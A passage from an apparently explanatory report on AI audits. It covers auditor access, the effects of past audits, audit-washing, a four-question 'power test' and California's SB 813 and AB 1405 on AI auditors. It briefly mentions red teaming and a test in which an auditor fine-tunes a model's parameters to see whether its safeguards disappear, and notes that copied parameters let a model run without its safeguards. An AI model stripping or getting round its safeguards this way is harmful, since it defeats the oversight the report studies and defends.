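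| Involving affected people | People can describe what the system did to them, but not what its owner plans to change | People can question the developers before the main decisions and check promises afterwards | Little direct use, though a specialist can investigate something participants suspect |
| Red teaming | Can find failures, but cannot show that none remain | Can aim attacks at known weak points and test what staff do when the system fails | Can search for weaknesses systematically and test whether safeguards survive changes to the model |

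Affected people who take part in an audit may benefit most from an honest answer about what can still be changed, which a developer can give without revealing secrets. Red teams gain more from access to the system's internals. In an example from Diakopoulos, an auditor who has a language model's parameters can train it a little further and see whether its safeguards disappear. This test matters most if outsiders will be able to retrain the model.

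Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than a system's outputs. According to a summary by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group (CDT, 2025), the paper holds that rigorous independent evaluation also requires information about training and deployment. Auditors do need that information to assess claims about how a developer built a system, but not for every audit, since the researchers who tested Crystal and Humantic AI needed only the scores.

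Access to one company may not be enough either. If the clinic's supplier had built its chatbot on another developer's model, the supplier could show auditors all its files and still be unable to explain how that model was trained.

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Someone who copies a model's parameters can run it without the developer's safeguards, and internal documents may contain trade secrets or patients' records. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. This position is weak because it lets the developer decide what is appropriate. The think tank interface wanted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to make outside assessment the default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The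 EU's AI Office would accredit assessors and ensure they protected commercial secrets.

Other remedies are more practical. The owner of a system can run an outsider's tests itself and send back the totals, as Amsterdam did for the journalists. An auditor can also work on the company's premises and computers, or publish a report with the sensitive passages removed and explain why. Ragnedda and Ruiu want public bodies' contracts with suppliers to guarantee independent testing and access to documentation, change logs and incident reports. These terms are easiest to get before the contract is signed, because the supplier still wants the sale.

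*Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from the UK government's technology department (DSIT), lists access to information among the assurance market's main problems, alongside quality, skills and innovation. Access doesn't guarantee that auditors can reach a conclusion, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). For example, METR still had doubts about Anthropic's methods after reading the company's internal risk report.

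### Which audits led to change

Birhane and colleagues found that few audits change anything, and that those by journalists had the most effect. They looked closely at two American news organisations, ProPublica and The Markup, whose investigations contributed to a settlement that made Facebook stop using a tool for targeting housing adverts, and to the end of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients. Campaigners and lawyers also had successes. The American Civil Liberties Union won a court order against algorithmic welfare cuts for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho, and work by the British group Foxglove led to the reversal of an algorithm for grading school exams.

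The academic studies had less visible results. Only 14% of the abstracts of studies that tested a product, model or algorithm mentioned accountability. Some academic audits, including *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of commercial face analysis, led to better products, but often only after years and with help from the press or activists.

Successful audits tended to have a specific target, a specific demand and an audience that could compel action. Critics said ORCAA's report on HireVue was too general to support any particular demand. However, a campaign with a narrow demand, such as fixing a hiring tool's error rate, may succeed and still leave the employer using a tool that should never have existed.

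This evidence doesn't prove that journalists are better auditors. Birhane and colleagues compared two of the most prominent news organisations with hundreds of ordinary academic papers, so the comparison favoured the journalists. Much of the consultancies' work is confidential, and any repairs it prompted may not be publicly known. The academic search also left out general journals such as *Science*, which published the health-cost study that led the manufacturer to work on a repair. Nobody has varied the auditor's independence, access and method separately across similar systems, which would be necessary to show that these conditions matter more.

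Later writers agree that an audit needs someone to act on it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cannot say whether the government adopted any of their recommendations on the child-welfare model. Diakopoulos describes audits as a source of information that regulators, courts and citizens then have to use. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Bogen warns that outside testing alone won't make the most advanced models safe.

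### Audit-washing

An audit without consequences can be worse than no audit. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses the term *audit-washing* for inadequate audits that give false assurance, letting a company get credit for work it hasn't done.

A common cause of misleading audits is that the company sets its own standard. When the FTC settles a privacy case, it often makes the company hire an outside assessor. Google's assessor compared the company's practices with the company's own goals and reported what looked like perfect compliance. During the same period, several courts ruled against Google in cases that included possible violations of wiretapping law.

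An honest audit can also serve mainly to improve a company's image. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. The auditors' 89-page final report, in July 2020, described some of the company's decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights", so a paying client doesn't always get a flattering report. But nothing obliged Facebook to act, and its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, announced that it would not make every change the auditors wanted. The company could still cite the audit as proof that it took civil rights seriously.

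A company can use any of the three methods for show. It can hold a workshop with patients and ignore what they say, red team only a feature it has already fixed, or publish a long list of assumptions that nobody will test. A reader can guard against this by checking what the company promised to do if the results were bad, and whether it made that promise before seeing them.

### The power test

Ragnedda and Ruiu proposed their *power test* in August 2026 to counter what they call "bias laundering", in which an audit makes a political choice look like a technical one. The test consists of four questions, which Amsterdam's Smart Check can illustrate:

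| Question | What the auditor should find out | Smart Check |
|---|---|---|
| Who defined the problem? | Who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and what would happen without AI | City officials chose it; some recipients' advocates wanted the city to work on benefit levels and paperwork instead |
| Who controls the system? | Who owns the data, model and computers, and whether the institution can leave its supplier | The city had enough control to show journalists the model and to end the pilot |
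| Who benefits, and who bears the errors? | Where the savings go, and who pays for delays, investigations and appeals | The city expected to save €2.4 million a year; wrongly flagged applicants risked an investigation and late payments |
| Who can contest the decision? | Whether people can correct their data, reach a responsible human and get a remedy in time, and whether they could influence the objective | The Participation Council could object to the project but could not stop it |

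Asking the first and last questions would have brought the recipients' main objections into the audit. Ragnedda and Ruiu would add these questions to existing impact assessments and purchasing rules rather than create a new agency to ask them. They would also make participation compulsory for important public systems under the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment, which currently leaves it optional.

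The test does not specify which answers count as a failure, so an institution could admit that it alone chose the objective and that nobody can contest it, and still carry on. An auditor paid by the institution may also be reluctant to tell it that its project has no good reason to exist. The questions would have more effect if a regulator or funder said which answers would stop a project. Even so, asking them takes few resources and gets the system's purpose into the audit report, and many can be answered without technical access.

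### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws that regulate AI auditors. Neither requires any company to commission an audit, although News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. The enacted texts are in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and *AB 1405* (2026).

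| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What it creates | A state designation for expert auditors, called independent verification organisations | A public register of AI auditors |
| Deadline | The Government Operations Agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 | The agency must open the register by 1 January 2029 |
| Must auditors take part? | No | Yes, from 1 January 2029, to offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" |
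| Payment by the audited company | Allowed at market rates, but never dependent on the result | Reasonable pay is allowed; other interests that would impair independence are not |
| Reporting | Designated organisations report every year on their methods, funding and governance | The auditor gives its report to the audited company; the law doesn't require publication |

A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A study like that of Obermeyer and colleagues, done on their own initiative, would apparently fall outside this definition, so the researchers would not have to register.

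AB 1405 has the more detailed rules. The auditor's report must give the audit's scope, results and supporting evidence, suggest remedies where appropriate, and say whether the company followed its own safety protocols. It must also disclose any material gaps in the auditor's access. Auditors must keep their evidence for at least ten years. They may not audit their own work or assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, had a responsible role at the company in the matter under audit. Their staff may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft also barred auditors from working for the company for a year afterwards, but the final law dropped this ban. Licensed accountants can satisfy the reporting and independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

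Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and auditing firms must not punish employees who do so. The agency can remove an offender from the register after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem.

SB 813 and AB 1405 permit all three alternatives to a fixed checklist but require none of them. Under SB 813, auditors who apply for designation propose their own benchmarks and methods, so one could propose a register of assumptions or a red team. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, which will probably favour fixed criteria. Neither law guarantees affected people a role in an audit. The agency must consult others "as appropriate" when it writes its SB 813 rules, and it may choose to include consumer and labour groups. Neither law gives auditors a right of access. If a company refuses to show an auditor its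 training data, the auditor must disclose this, but only in a report to that company.

Six days after the signing, CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warned that badly designed rules for outside assessment could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York's hiring law as apparently too narrow to change what employers do. The first two criticisms could also apply to California's laws, because they largely let auditors and their clients choose which risks and harms to assess.

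The final SB 813 handles audits in lawsuits better than its drafts did. One draft would have made courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its system, which would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it, so a patient harmed by a certified chatbot can still argue that the auditors tested the wrong thing.
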